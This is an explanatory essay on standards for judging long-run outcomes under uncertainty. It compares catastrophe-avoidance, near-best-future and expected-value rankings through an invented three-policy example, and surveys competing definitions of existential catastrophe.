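# How to define a good long-run outcome under uncertainty about the future

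## The question and a worked example

Longtermism is the view that people today should be particularly concerned with ensuring that the far future goes well. Longtermists, and anyone else who cares how things turn out over centuries and millennia, need a standard for judging whether one policy's spread of possible results is better than another's. Several standards seem reasonable, but they rank policies differently.

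Suppose two people both want a good future and have the same factual beliefs about what each available policy would lead to. They can still rank the policies in exactly opposite order without either making a mistake. She ranks policies by how unlikely they make human extinction or an outcome about as worthless, while he ranks them by how likely they make a future close to the best humanity could achieve. A policy that makes civilisation safer but also permanently second-rate can therefore come first in her ranking and last in his.

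*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives a hypothetical case of a similar split. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation at every future time by 5%. Someone who only wants to minimise the risk of extinction should support the world government, but someone who wants to maximise expected value should oppose it. If the undiminished future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and all other risks are ignored, the status quo has an expected value of 99, compared with a certain 95 under the world government.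 On this measure, the world government would be worse if it caused any permanent loss above 1%. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate these figures, so the case is not evidence about what an actual world government would do, but it shows how people who agree on the facts can still disagree about which standard to use.

### Outcomes, prospects and expected value

An *outcome* is one complete way the future could go, with no uncertainty left in it. A policy gives us a *prospect*, which is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Nobody gets to choose which of those outcomes will happen.

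Probability here means roughly the degree of confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available, as Nick Bostrom proposes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). It can't be a frequency, because the future of civilisation happens only once. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Walking in is risky for someone who can't tell, even if the cave is in fact empty. A policy's outcome can likewise be better or worse than its prospects, so a standard for choosing policies has to be based on their prospects.

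The *value* of an outcome is a number for how good it is, from an impartial point of view. Even identifying a risk requires such a number, or at least a ranking of outcomes. Bostrom points out that a risk is a prospect that one evaluates negatively, so nobody can say whether something is a risk, or how serious it is, without first specifying a standard of evaluation. Using the term "value" doesn't require believing in objective moral facts. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, that someone who rejects such facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

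The *expected value* of a prospect is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of an outcome worth 0 and an outcome worth 1 has an expected value of 0.5. The term can be slightly misleading, because neither outcome is worth 0.5.

Averages of this kind are very sensitive to small chances of enormous outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, show this with the number of future people. If the forecast is 10 billion lives per century for a million years, a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. A 1% chance that there will instead be a trillion lives per century for 100 million years multiplies the original number by about 100, even though the most likely future hasn't changed. Whether a sensible standard should behave this way is one of the harder questions in the subject.

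Greaves and MacAskill go beyond plain longtermism and defend *strong longtermism*, the view that nothing about what people do now matters more than its effect on the far future. Their more exact version is that, in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to begin a surprisingly long time from now, say 100 years. Their thesis is about where most of the value at stake lies, and it doesn't settle whether to be cautious or ambitious with that value. They also say that it doesn't presuppose expected value as the measure, though they use expected value in their calculations. The two people who rank policies in opposite order could therefore both be strong longtermists.

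A standard for good outcomes is only part of morality. MacAskill describes his subject as the consequentialist part of ethics, which concerns bringing about good outcomes, and he denies that anyone must always maximise the good whatever the sacrifice or the means. Special obligations to people alive now might reasonably override a small gain in the long-run prospect, but they don't help determine which prospect is better.

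How good an outcome is also depends on who lives in it, but philosophers disagree deeply about how. Population ethics compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people, or different people. On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a *critical-level view*, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains, one subtracts a positive constant from each person's welfare before adding it up, so an extra life barely worth living makes the outcome worse. On a *person-affecting view*, there is no reason to add happy lives for their own sake. Greaves's survey *Population axiology* reports a series of proofs that no theory can satisfy every condition that seems compelling at first sight. New theories still appear, including the one in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026).

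### How the dispute arose

The modern argument starts with Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). On his most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes over ten trillion potential human lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years while human choices can shift the date of settlement by only years or decades. On the total view, reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He allowed that a person-affecting view weakens the conclusion. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy those resources, sudden extinction would deprive each existing person of perhaps 40 years of life, a disaster roughly as large as world poverty or disease.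 His 2012 paper, published in *Global Policy* in 2013, proposed "Maxipok", the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) then proposed to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. It called the opposite, an event after which expected value is much higher than before, an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The research organisation Forethought reopened the dispute in August 2025 with *Better Futures*, where MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is a priority of similar size to making sure that it survives. In January 2026 Forethought published MacAskill and Assadi's direct attack on Maxipok, as well as *Viatopia*,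 an essay arguing that almost nobody has offered a positive vision of what should come after superintelligent AI.

### Three policies

A small example with invented numbers makes it easier to see what each standard does.

The example sorts every possible future into five classes. A *hellish* future is worse than extinction because it contains vast suffering or other bad things. An *empty* future contains almost nothing of value, either because humanity has died out or because something as worthless as extinction has replaced it. In a *mediocre* future, civilisation survives but achieves only a tenth of what it could have. A *mostly great* future achieves most of that potential, and a *near-best* future achieves nearly all of it. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse measure value against a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which has a value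 of 1. They define a near-best future as having at least 90% of that value and a mostly great future as having at least 50%, so every near-best future is also mostly great. In the example, however, the "mostly great" class includes only futures that fall short of near-best, and each class has a single round value.

| Class of future | Value | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
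| Hellish | −1 | 0.5% | 5% | 2% |
| Empty | 0 | 9.5% | 25% | 18% |
| Mediocre | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| Mostly great | 0.6 | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Near-best | 1 | 5% | 25% | 10% |

Policy A is cautious and will probably lead to a civilisation that survives but achieves little. Policy B is a gamble, with large chances of both the best and the worst outcomes. Policy C will most likely lead to a future that is very good but clearly not the best available.

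Count hellish and empty futures together as catastrophes, and A has a 10% chance of catastrophe, B 30% and C 20%. Anyone who wants to minimise that chance should choose A. The chance of a near-best future is 5% under A, 25% under B and 10% under C, so anyone who wants to maximise that should choose B. For expected value, multiply each probability by the value of its class and add:

- Policy A: (0.005 × −1) + (0.095 × 0) + (0.70 × 0.1) + (0.15 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.205
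- Policy B: (0.05 × −1) + (0.25 × 0) + (0.30 × 0.1) + (0.15 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 1) = 0.32
- Policy C: (0.02 × −1) + (0.18 × 0) + (0.20 × 0.1) + (0.50 × 0.6) + (0.10 × 1) = 0.40

So C has the highest expected value. Since an empty future has value 0, by this measure a prospect worth 0.40 is as good as a 40% chance of a best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction.

| Standard | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Choice |
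|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of catastrophe | 10% | 30% | 20% | A |
| Highest chance of a near-best future | 5% | 25% | 10% | B |
| Highest expected value | 0.205 | 0.32 | 0.40 | C |

The person who counts catastrophes ranks the policies A, C, B, and the person who counts near-best futures ranks them in the reverse order. C is second on both lists, but it has the highest expected value by a fair margin because its 50% chance of a mostly great future contributes 0.30 of its total of 0.40. Both people undervalue that chance, since the first treats a mostly great future as no better than a mediocre one and the second treats it as no better than an empty planet.

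The comparison between A and B depends heavily on the assumed values. Moving from A to B takes 40 percentage points of probability out of the mediocre class and shifts half of them to near-best and half to catastrophe. The half that goes to near-best adds 0.9 per unit of probability, or 0.18 in total. Of the other half, 15.5 points go to empty and lose 0.1 per unit (about 0.016), while 4.5 points go to hellish and lose 1.1 per unit (about 0.05). B comes out ahead by 0.115, but only because the example values a mediocre future at just 0.1. Someone who thinks that a decent, ordinary civilisation lasting millions of years is already most of what one could hope for would value it much more highly, and the same probabilities would then favour A. The −1 for a hellish future is just as open to challenge. It simplifies the arithmetic by assuming that the worst futures are exactly as bad as the best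 are good.

None of this makes C the right policy. To reach a verdict that deserves any confidence, someone has to settle a series of questions, more or less in this order:

1. What do 0 and 1 stand for on the scale of value, and how far apart are the futures in between?
2. Which futures count as catastrophes? Some of the mediocre ones might belong there.
3. Which futures count as excellent: only the near-best, or the mostly great as well?
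4. Can a single probability, at either end, serve as the whole standard?
5. If not, what rule should combine the bad end of the range with the good end?
6. How much should hellish futures weigh against the rest?
7. Is it reasonable to pay something in expected value for a safer prospect, and what should one do when nobody knows the probabilities?
8. How should people who disagree about what is good, or who are unsure of it themselves, arrive at a common ranking?
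9. Which nearer and more visible target could stand in for a result that lies millions of years away?

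## Setting the scale of value

The expected values of policies A, B and C depend on five invented numbers, from −1 for a hellish future to 1 for a near-best one. Anyone defending such numbers has to explain what they measure, what 0 and 1 represent, and how to score futures that fall between them.

### What to measure

The simplest candidate is the state of the world at a chosen date, such as the year 3000. People can picture such a state, and someone will eventually be able to check it. But it leaves out everything before and after that date, including how long the good things last. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), shows how much this can matter. He finds that whether it would be good to bring all kinds of progress forward by a year depends crucially on whether humanity's end would also come sooner.

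As a simplified example, suppose quality of life is worth 1 this year and rises by 1 every year until humanity dies out after ten years, for a total of 55. If progress comes a year sooner, so that this year is already worth 2, and humanity still dies out after ten years, the total rises to 65. If extinction also comes a year sooner, the total falls to 54, because humanity has in effect skipped its first year and gained nothing in return. In both cases, comparing any one of the first nine years with the original scenario would show an improvement.

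This is a good reason to measure the whole trajectory. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord draws a curve of humanity's value at each moment and takes the value of our future to be the area under it. The value of changing course is then the area between the old curve and the new one, so he can compare reducing existential risk with, for example, improving the values that guide humanity. Using the area assumes that only the sum matters, so a civilisation that climbs from misery to bliss has the same value as one that declines from bliss to misery through the same stages. Someone who thinks that is wrong can still evaluate whole trajectories, but needs a measure other than the area.

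Ord's curve covers only humanity. In the forum discussion *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a reader asked about the animals that would outlive us, and Ord replied that he didn't intend his trajectories to measure all the value in the universe. There is a strong argument for trying to measure all of it. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that benevolence is fundamentally a desire for the world to be better, rather than a desire to be the one who improves it. In practice, though, the universe may contain a vast number of alien civilisations that we can neither observe nor affect, and including their value would add an enormous unknown to every comparison.

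Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to *Better Futures*, by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, removes the unknown value the universe would have had without us by counting only the difference we make. That difference is how good the universe is with intelligent life from Earth, minus how good it would have been otherwise. This doesn't change how policies rank by expected value, because the same amount is subtracted from each one.

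Measuring an act by the difference it makes is convenient if one takes plain averages of that difference, but it can mislead people who are cautious about the difference they make. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and an act would add 11 in the first case and destroy 10 in the second. If we act, the universe ends up worth 0 or 11 with equal probability, rather than 0 or 10. Acting gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any level of value, and a better chance of reaching 11 (decision theorists say that it *stochastically dominates* doing nothing). But someone who looks only at the difference sees an even gamble between gaining 11 and losing 10, and a cautious person would turn that down. Greaves and colleagues show that combining a difference-making measure with risk aversion in a natural way leads to violations of stochastic dominance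 like this one.

### Placing futures by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, give guaranteed extinction the value 0 and a guaranteed best feasible future the value 1. Every other future gets its number from a choice. On one side is the future F for certain. On the other is a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Some value of *p* makes the two exactly equally good, and that *p* is the value of F:

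v(F) = *p* exactly when F is as good as the gamble (*p*: best feasible future; 1 − *p*: extinction)

A future is therefore worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. A future worse than extinction is worth −1 if a 50–50 gamble between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

This gives the invented numbers a meaning that people can dispute. Valuing a mediocre future at 0.1 means that a guarantee of it, with civilisation surviving for perhaps millions of years, is only as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance that everyone dies. Many people would reject that. If they would give up the guarantee only for a better than 49% chance of the best future, and the other numbers stayed the same, policy A would have the highest expected value of the three.

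Under this method, equal steps on the scale also have equal value. Going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second step crosses the halfway mark.

Numbers of this kind exist only if judgements about which prospects are better obey the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for expected utility theory:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
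- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Independence*: if X is better than Y, then a gamble that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise is better than the same gamble with Y in place of X.

Completeness and continuity guarantee that the question about the gamble has an answer. The other two axioms make the answers consistent, so that the better of two prospects is always the one with the higher expected value. All four can be disputed. Someone who thinks that no prize could justify any chance of a hellish future, however small, rejects continuity and so cannot place such a future anywhere on the scale. But as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, the axioms don't presuppose consequentialism,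 since they concern only which prospects are better.

### When two futures can't be compared

Completeness may be the hardest of the four to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it a very substantive assumption. Someone might compare a future of deep friendship and great art on one small planet with a future of simple, intense happiness across a thousand planets, and judge that neither is better. If the two were equal in value, adding one more happy year to the first should make it better. If it still isn't better, the two weren't equal, and the person can't rank them.

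Such a person has no single answer to the question about the gamble. They might say that a mostly great future is clearly better than a 30% chance of the best feasible future, clearly worse than a 70% chance, and not comparable with anything in between. A natural approach is to try every value from 0.3 to 0.7 for the mostly great future, and to call one policy better than another only if it has the higher expected value at all of them.

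| Value of a mostly great future | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.205 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.335 | 0.45 |

Policy A comes last in every row, so this person can still reject it. But B beats C in the first row and loses to it in the others (the two change places at about 0.37), so this person can't rank B against C. How much incomparability limits the ranking of policies therefore depends on which futures it affects and how much probability the policies give them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite a result by Erik Carlson that some incomplete views still allow measurement on a ratio scale, though they go on to consider only complete views.

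### Other life and the zero point

In a universe without us, somebody else might use the resources we would have used. The Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so another species could evolve high intelligence and build a civilisation, or aliens could settle our part of the cosmos. Forethought considers the first more likely than not if only *Homo sapiens* died out, and gives the second about even odds if no intelligent life from Earth settled it, but admits that it's hard to know.

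The *Supplement* contains a formula for the effect of aliens on *Flourishing*, written F, which is the expected value of the future given that we avoid existential catastrophe. Before one takes aliens into account, let f\* be the value of a best feasible future and f the expected value, so that F = f/f\*. Let A be the fraction of our resources that aliens would use in our absence. Suppose that we and the aliens would split those contested resources evenly, that both sides would on average use them equally well, and that value is proportional to resources. By taking half of the contested share, we deprive the universe of fA/2 that the aliens would have produced. Forethought subtracts that loss from both the average case and the best case:

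F = (f − fA/2) / (f\* − fA/2)

Subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 makes it smaller, so F falls. With f\* = 1, f = 0.1 and A = 0.5, F goes from 0.1 to about 0.077.

The formula seems to be missing a term. If the two sides split the contested resources, we also lose half of them, a further loss of fA/2 in the average case and f\*A/2 in the best case. With those losses included, F is 0.05/0.725, or about 0.069. Forethought's conclusion still holds, and the effect is somewhat larger.

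Aliens also affect where zero should be set. Suppose AI systems take over and fill space with worthless structures. That would score 0 in an otherwise empty universe, but here it scores −0.025 because the structures displace aliens who would have done some good. Preventing such a takeover would then technically count as improving the futures in which we survive. Forethought doesn't want to win its argument through this reclassification, so for this comparison it proposes measuring value as whatever Earth-originating life adds above a takeover by non-sentient AIs that spread and pursue some valueless goal, such as making paperclips.

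Forethought adds that aliens still lower F on the new baseline, but this doesn't seem to follow under the even-split assumption. The aliens lose the same half whether we or the AIs take it, so their loss cancels out. That leaves an expected value of 0.075 and a best-case value of 0.75, so F is again 0.1. Whether alien neighbours lower humanity's score at all therefore depends on which empty-looking future we assign a value of zero.

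### A top that moves

The top of the scale, 1, is set at the 99.99th percentile, so about one future in 10,000 is at least that good, and values above 1 are possible. The *Supplement* takes this percentile from "your probability distribution over value", so people with different beliefs have different scales. Suppose one person gives a vast interstellar civilisation a probability of one in a thousand, and another gives it one in a hundred thousand. Only the first person has that civilisation at the top of the scale. If it would be a million times as valuable as the best future confined to our solar system, the first person scores that smaller future at one millionth, while the second scores it at 1.

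The same thing can happen to one person over time. Suppose she values the best feasible future at 1,000 in some fixed unit and expects a future worth 100, so F is 0.1. She then learns that most of the galaxies she had counted on are out of reach, and revises the figures to 200 and 40. Her F has doubled to 0.2, even though the value she expects has fallen from 100 to 40. Forethought recognises this problem and holds f\* fixed when it compares F before and after an intervention.

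A policy that doubled the value of every possible outcome would cause the opposite error. It would also double the top of the scale, so F would not improve. To avoid this, Moorhouse and MacAskill define the top by the beliefs of an observer who is much better informed than we are but still doesn't know how chaotic processes will turn out. They then hold the top fixed. Nobody knows what that observer believes, so in practice people will still have to guess where 1 lies.

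### Mistakes in reading the scale

With extinction at 0, policy C (0.40) is almost twice as good as policy A (0.205). If the hellish future is at 0 instead, every score rises by 1 and C is only 16% better than A. If the mediocre future is at 0, every score is 0.1 lower than with extinction at 0, and C is nearly three times as good as A. As long as both scores stay positive, lowering the zero brings their ratio closer to 1, and raising it has the opposite effect. Moving the zero doesn't change the ranking, or the size of the gap between A and B relative to the gap between B and C. Temperature works the same way. 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, which are not in that ratio. A claim that one prospect is "ten times better" than another therefore means nothing unless the speaker says which outcome is at zero.

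People also tend to hear "near zero" as "bleak", which makes futures in which humanity survives look worse than they are. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse accepts that his and MacAskill's wording invites this reading, and calls it a potential "missing mood". A future far better than today's world can score close to zero because the best feasible future, which sets the top of the scale, is so much better still. The joy and freedom in the lower-scoring future "would be entirely real". Even our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. If value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would score about one 20-billionth, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

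Moorhouse's reply settles how to feel about such a future, but it doesn't change what the score implies about gambles. If a wonderful civilisation confined to our solar system scores 0.00001, then a guarantee of it is worse than a 0.002% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. Anyone who would prefer the guarantee on reflection doesn't believe the score and should raise it.

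Mixing two scales in one comparison is harder to spot, since the numbers look alike. Suppose all life on Earth dies and aliens later fill our part of the cosmos with flourishing societies. The *Supplement* scores this future at 0, because Earth-originating life has made no lasting difference. *No Easy Eutopia* defines extinction as humanity dying out with no morally valuable successor replacing it, so if the aliens count as successors, the same future could score well above 0. Or suppose one analyst ignores aliens and scores the future at 0.1, while another includes them and scores it at 0.069. If each evaluates a different policy, the first analyst's policy starts with an advantage of about 45% because of the scale alone. The error favours whichever option was scored on the more generous scale, so its direction is predictable only when the zero and top of both scales are stated.

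## Deciding which futures count as catastrophes

In the worked example, the person who wants to avoid catastrophe adds up the hellish and empty futures but leaves out the mediocre ones. Whether she should leave them out depends on the definition of existential catastrophe, which is not settled. Greaves (2023) surveys the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Most define it as a kind of event, such as a war or a takeover, whereas the example sorts complete outcomes. These approaches are compatible because an event can determine which class of future we end up in, or shift probability from one class to another.

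### Extinction alone

The simplest definition of a catastrophe is human extinction, but it needs refining. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. If our descendants evolve into a new species, or move to other planets and live just as well there, that isn't necessarily terrible. Greaves settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

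Counting only human extinction as a catastrophe is fairly clear, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means. But this definition leaves out disasters that seem about as bad. A nuclear war could permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence farming. Extreme climate change could permanently shrink the population that the Earth can support, without making extinction more likely.

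Even when humanity does go extinct, the extinction definition can label the wrong event as the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although humanity lost most of its future when the regime took over.

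### Actual loss or expected loss

To include such cases, Greaves uses extinction as a benchmark and defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. In one version of this definition, based on what actually happens, an event counts if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She defines that value as what we would lose if humanity died out immediately but painlessly. Because this is a difference between two values, the fraction doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set.

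Under this version, nobody can be certain at the time that a catastrophe has happened, because a dictatorship that looks permanent may fall after ten years. This isn't a serious problem, because preventing a takeover that would probably be permanent still reduces existential risk.

A stranger consequence is that small kindnesses can be existential catastrophes. Suppose someone helps a pedestrian across the road. This slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children founds a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds it a little odd, but possibly correct, to call the help a catastrophe. Calling it one gives nobody a reason to stop helping, since refusing could just as easily have led to a tyranny. We also can't avoid this result by counting only the harm within the event itself, because that would leave out most of what makes extinction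 so bad, which is the loss of the long future.

One could instead require the harm to be reasonably predictable. But then it is simpler to go by the loss of a large fraction of expected value, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do. Greaves turns their definition into a formula:

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here E[V, p] is the expected value of the future given our present probabilities *p*, and p_C and p_X are those probabilities adjusted for the event C and for immediate, painless extinction. The left side is the expected value lost if C happens, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost if extinction happens. C is an existential catastrophe if the first loss is greater than the fraction α of the second. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says that 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is vague.

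In the worked example, extinction is worth 0, so the bracket equals the policy's expected value. Suppose an event fixes the future at mediocre, with a value of 0.1. This destroys 51% of the expected value under policy A, which was 0.205, and 75% under policy C, which was 0.40. In both cases, the event is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

Like expected value, this definition is sensitive to small chances of enormous outcomes. If value is proportional to the number of lives, an event that ruled out the 1% chance of a vastly larger civilisation in the earlier population forecast would eliminate about 99% of expected value. It would be an existential catastrophe even at the stricter α, although the most likely future would be unchanged. People who find this absurd are objecting to expected value, and Greaves allows them to replace it in the definition with their preferred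 way of valuing prospects.

### Learning about a disaster

The formula requires us to adjust our probabilities for an event, which we can do in more than one way. We have to calculate the adjustment from the probabilities we have now rather than wait to see how someone's probabilities change, because extinction would leave nobody whose probabilities could change.

The usual calculation is *conditioning*, in which we discard every possibility where the event doesn't happen and scale up the probabilities of the rest so they add to 100%. Greaves tests it on a case called *Secret lock-in*, in which a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Is it an existential catastrophe if everyone else finds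 out?

Suppose the future is worth 0.4 if the people can overthrow the regime and 0 if they can't, and their evidence gives a 20% probability that they can't. The expected value is then 0.32. If the discovery raises the probability that they can't to 99%, the expected value falls to 0.004, so the discovery is an existential catastrophe at either α. This seems wrong, because the people lost their future when the dictators took over and only learned of the loss through the discovery.

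Greaves prefers *counterfactual imaging*, which asks what would be the case if the event happened, holding fixed everything that the event doesn't cause. The probability of each possibility without the discovery moves to the possibilities that would have been the case had the discovery happened. Finding evidence doesn't make a regime permanent, so the probability of a possibility with a vulnerable regime moves to one in which the regime is still vulnerable and people have found misleading evidence. The probability that the regime is permanent stays at 20% and expected value stays at 0.32, so the discovery isn't a catastrophe. The takeover is still a catastrophe, because it causes the loss.

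The same distinction matters in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Taking only one of two boxes is good evidence that a reliable predictor has already put a fortune in it, but doesn't cause the fortune to be there. Conditioning favours taking one box, and imaging favours taking both.

Greaves thinks this makes little difference in practice. Plausibly, anything people did to make the bad news less likely would also make good news about the regime less likely, so even someone who used conditioning would have no reason to avoid finding out.

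Past disasters that people already know about are harder to handle. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the probabilities people hold in 2023 already account for it. Adjusting them for the takeover changes nothing, so the formula gives a loss of zero. A natural fix is to use the probabilities from before the takeover.

Another approach, the one Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind, is to replace probabilities based on evidence with objective chances. An existential catastrophe is then a large drop over time in the expected value calculated from those chances. This gives the right answer in Secret lock-in, since the chance of escape collapses at the takeover whether or not anyone knows. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has had a probability of 1 all along, so expected value could never drop. The chances would have to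 come from a less fundamental description of the world, of the kind President Kennedy relied on when he put the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves finds the choice of description an unhelpful complication, and on balance prefers evidence and imaging.

### Loss of potential

The best-known definitions describe catastrophe in terms of potential rather than value. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later and more familiar wording covers premature extinction and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He says that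 losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia.

One could define potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects that, strictly speaking, almost nothing ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could reassemble humanity atom by atom.

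Her more realistic objection is a case called *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, in which a global dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still achievable, so on this reading humanity has lost hardly any potential. Yet the concept is supposed to cover this sort of event.

Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This definition excludes many scenarios, such as a permanent dictatorship, that are frightening because we don't expect humanity to follow that course. Greaves concludes that the only sensible way to understand potential is as expected value, in which case it's clearer to say "expected value".

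I think that conclusion holds up well in the escape-hatch case. Suppose expected value was 0.40 before the takeover, the dictatorship is worth nothing, and there is a 1% chance of an overthrow that would restore expected value to 0.40. The takeover then reduces expected value to 0.004, a loss of 99%. If the regime later eliminates any chance of overthrow, the remaining 0.004 is lost, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this is a second existential catastrophe. But the second loss is only about a hundredth the size of the first. Because the definition measures each loss against the expected value left at the time, two events can both be existential catastrophes even though preventing one matters far more than preventing the other.

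### Whether the loss must be permanent

Bostrom's definition requires permanence, and Ord intends his to as well. An expected-value definition doesn't require it, which Greaves shows with a hypothetical case called *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the expected number who will live after 2200, and all of them live in constant torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction.

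Greaves nevertheless includes permanence in her preferred definition. She considers the case of the sadist's century unrealistic and wants to focus on the real dangers, which would all lower the value of the future from then on. That is a reasonable way to choose research topics, but it works poorly for comparing prospects. If the whole trajectory is what matters, an enormous loss is just as bad when it happens quickly. Anyone who keeps the permanence condition should still count the sadist's century in full when calculating expected value.

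The requirement that a loss be permanent also needs careful wording. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that if humanity escapes from a dictatorship and recovers, the loss of potential wasn't permanent, so it is odd to call the takeover a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. An expected-value definition can avoid this by requiring only that the expected loss, given the evidence at the time, be spread across the rest of the future.

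### Where to draw the line

A locked-in mediocre future is the difficult case for all these definitions. Bostrom counts *flawed realisation*, in which humanity develops mature technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops such technology. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but in passages quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* he says that "very little remains" of our potential after an existential catastrophe. He adds that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would count if our potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, because the child may not suffer at the time but has lost a great deal. A future worth a tenth of what we could have achieved plausibly counts under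 both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions.

It isn't a catastrophe by the much lower line in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, which defines an existential catastrophe as something that essentially guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, or 0.001 on the scale of the worked example. The definition allows this margin because even a future under misaligned AI would probably have some slight value, positive or negative. If the line were exactly zero, avoiding such a future would not count as avoiding catastrophe. Forethought considers this a natural way to make precise how people use the term. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, similarly describes the prevailing approach as trying to avoid "roughly zero-value futures".

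For an event that fixes the future at a single positive value, the two approaches give these upper limits:

| Outlook before the event | Greaves, α = 50% | Greaves, α = 90% | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (0.205) | 0.1025 | 0.0205 | 0.001 |
| Policy B (0.32) | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Policy C (0.40) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

A mediocre future is worth a hundred times Forethought's limit, so it counts as surviving, though with little flourishing. Taken literally, Forethought's definition also counts a hellish future as surviving, because that future's value, −1, is far from zero.

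Forethought's threshold looks very low, but very good futures can fall below it if the top of the scale is high enough. If value is proportional to resources, even an ideal society confined to the Milky Way scores far below 0.001, so an event that guaranteed such a society would count as an existential catastrophe, which is far from what most people mean by the term.

Greaves's line causes a different problem if we use it to compare policies, because it moves with the outlook. If α is 50% and we measure each policy against its own expected value, a mediocre future counts as a catastrophe under A, which gives A an 80% chance of catastrophe. Suppose two percentage points of probability then move from mostly great to mediocre. A's expected value falls to 0.195, and a mediocre future is only 49% below that, so it no longer counts. A's chance of catastrophe drops to 10%, even though the policy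 has become worse. To compare policies fairly, we need to use the same line for all of them.

Where we put that line can change which policy is safest:

| Futures that count as catastrophes | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellish and empty | 10% | 30% | 20% | A |
| Hellish, empty and mediocre | 80% | 60% | 40% | C |

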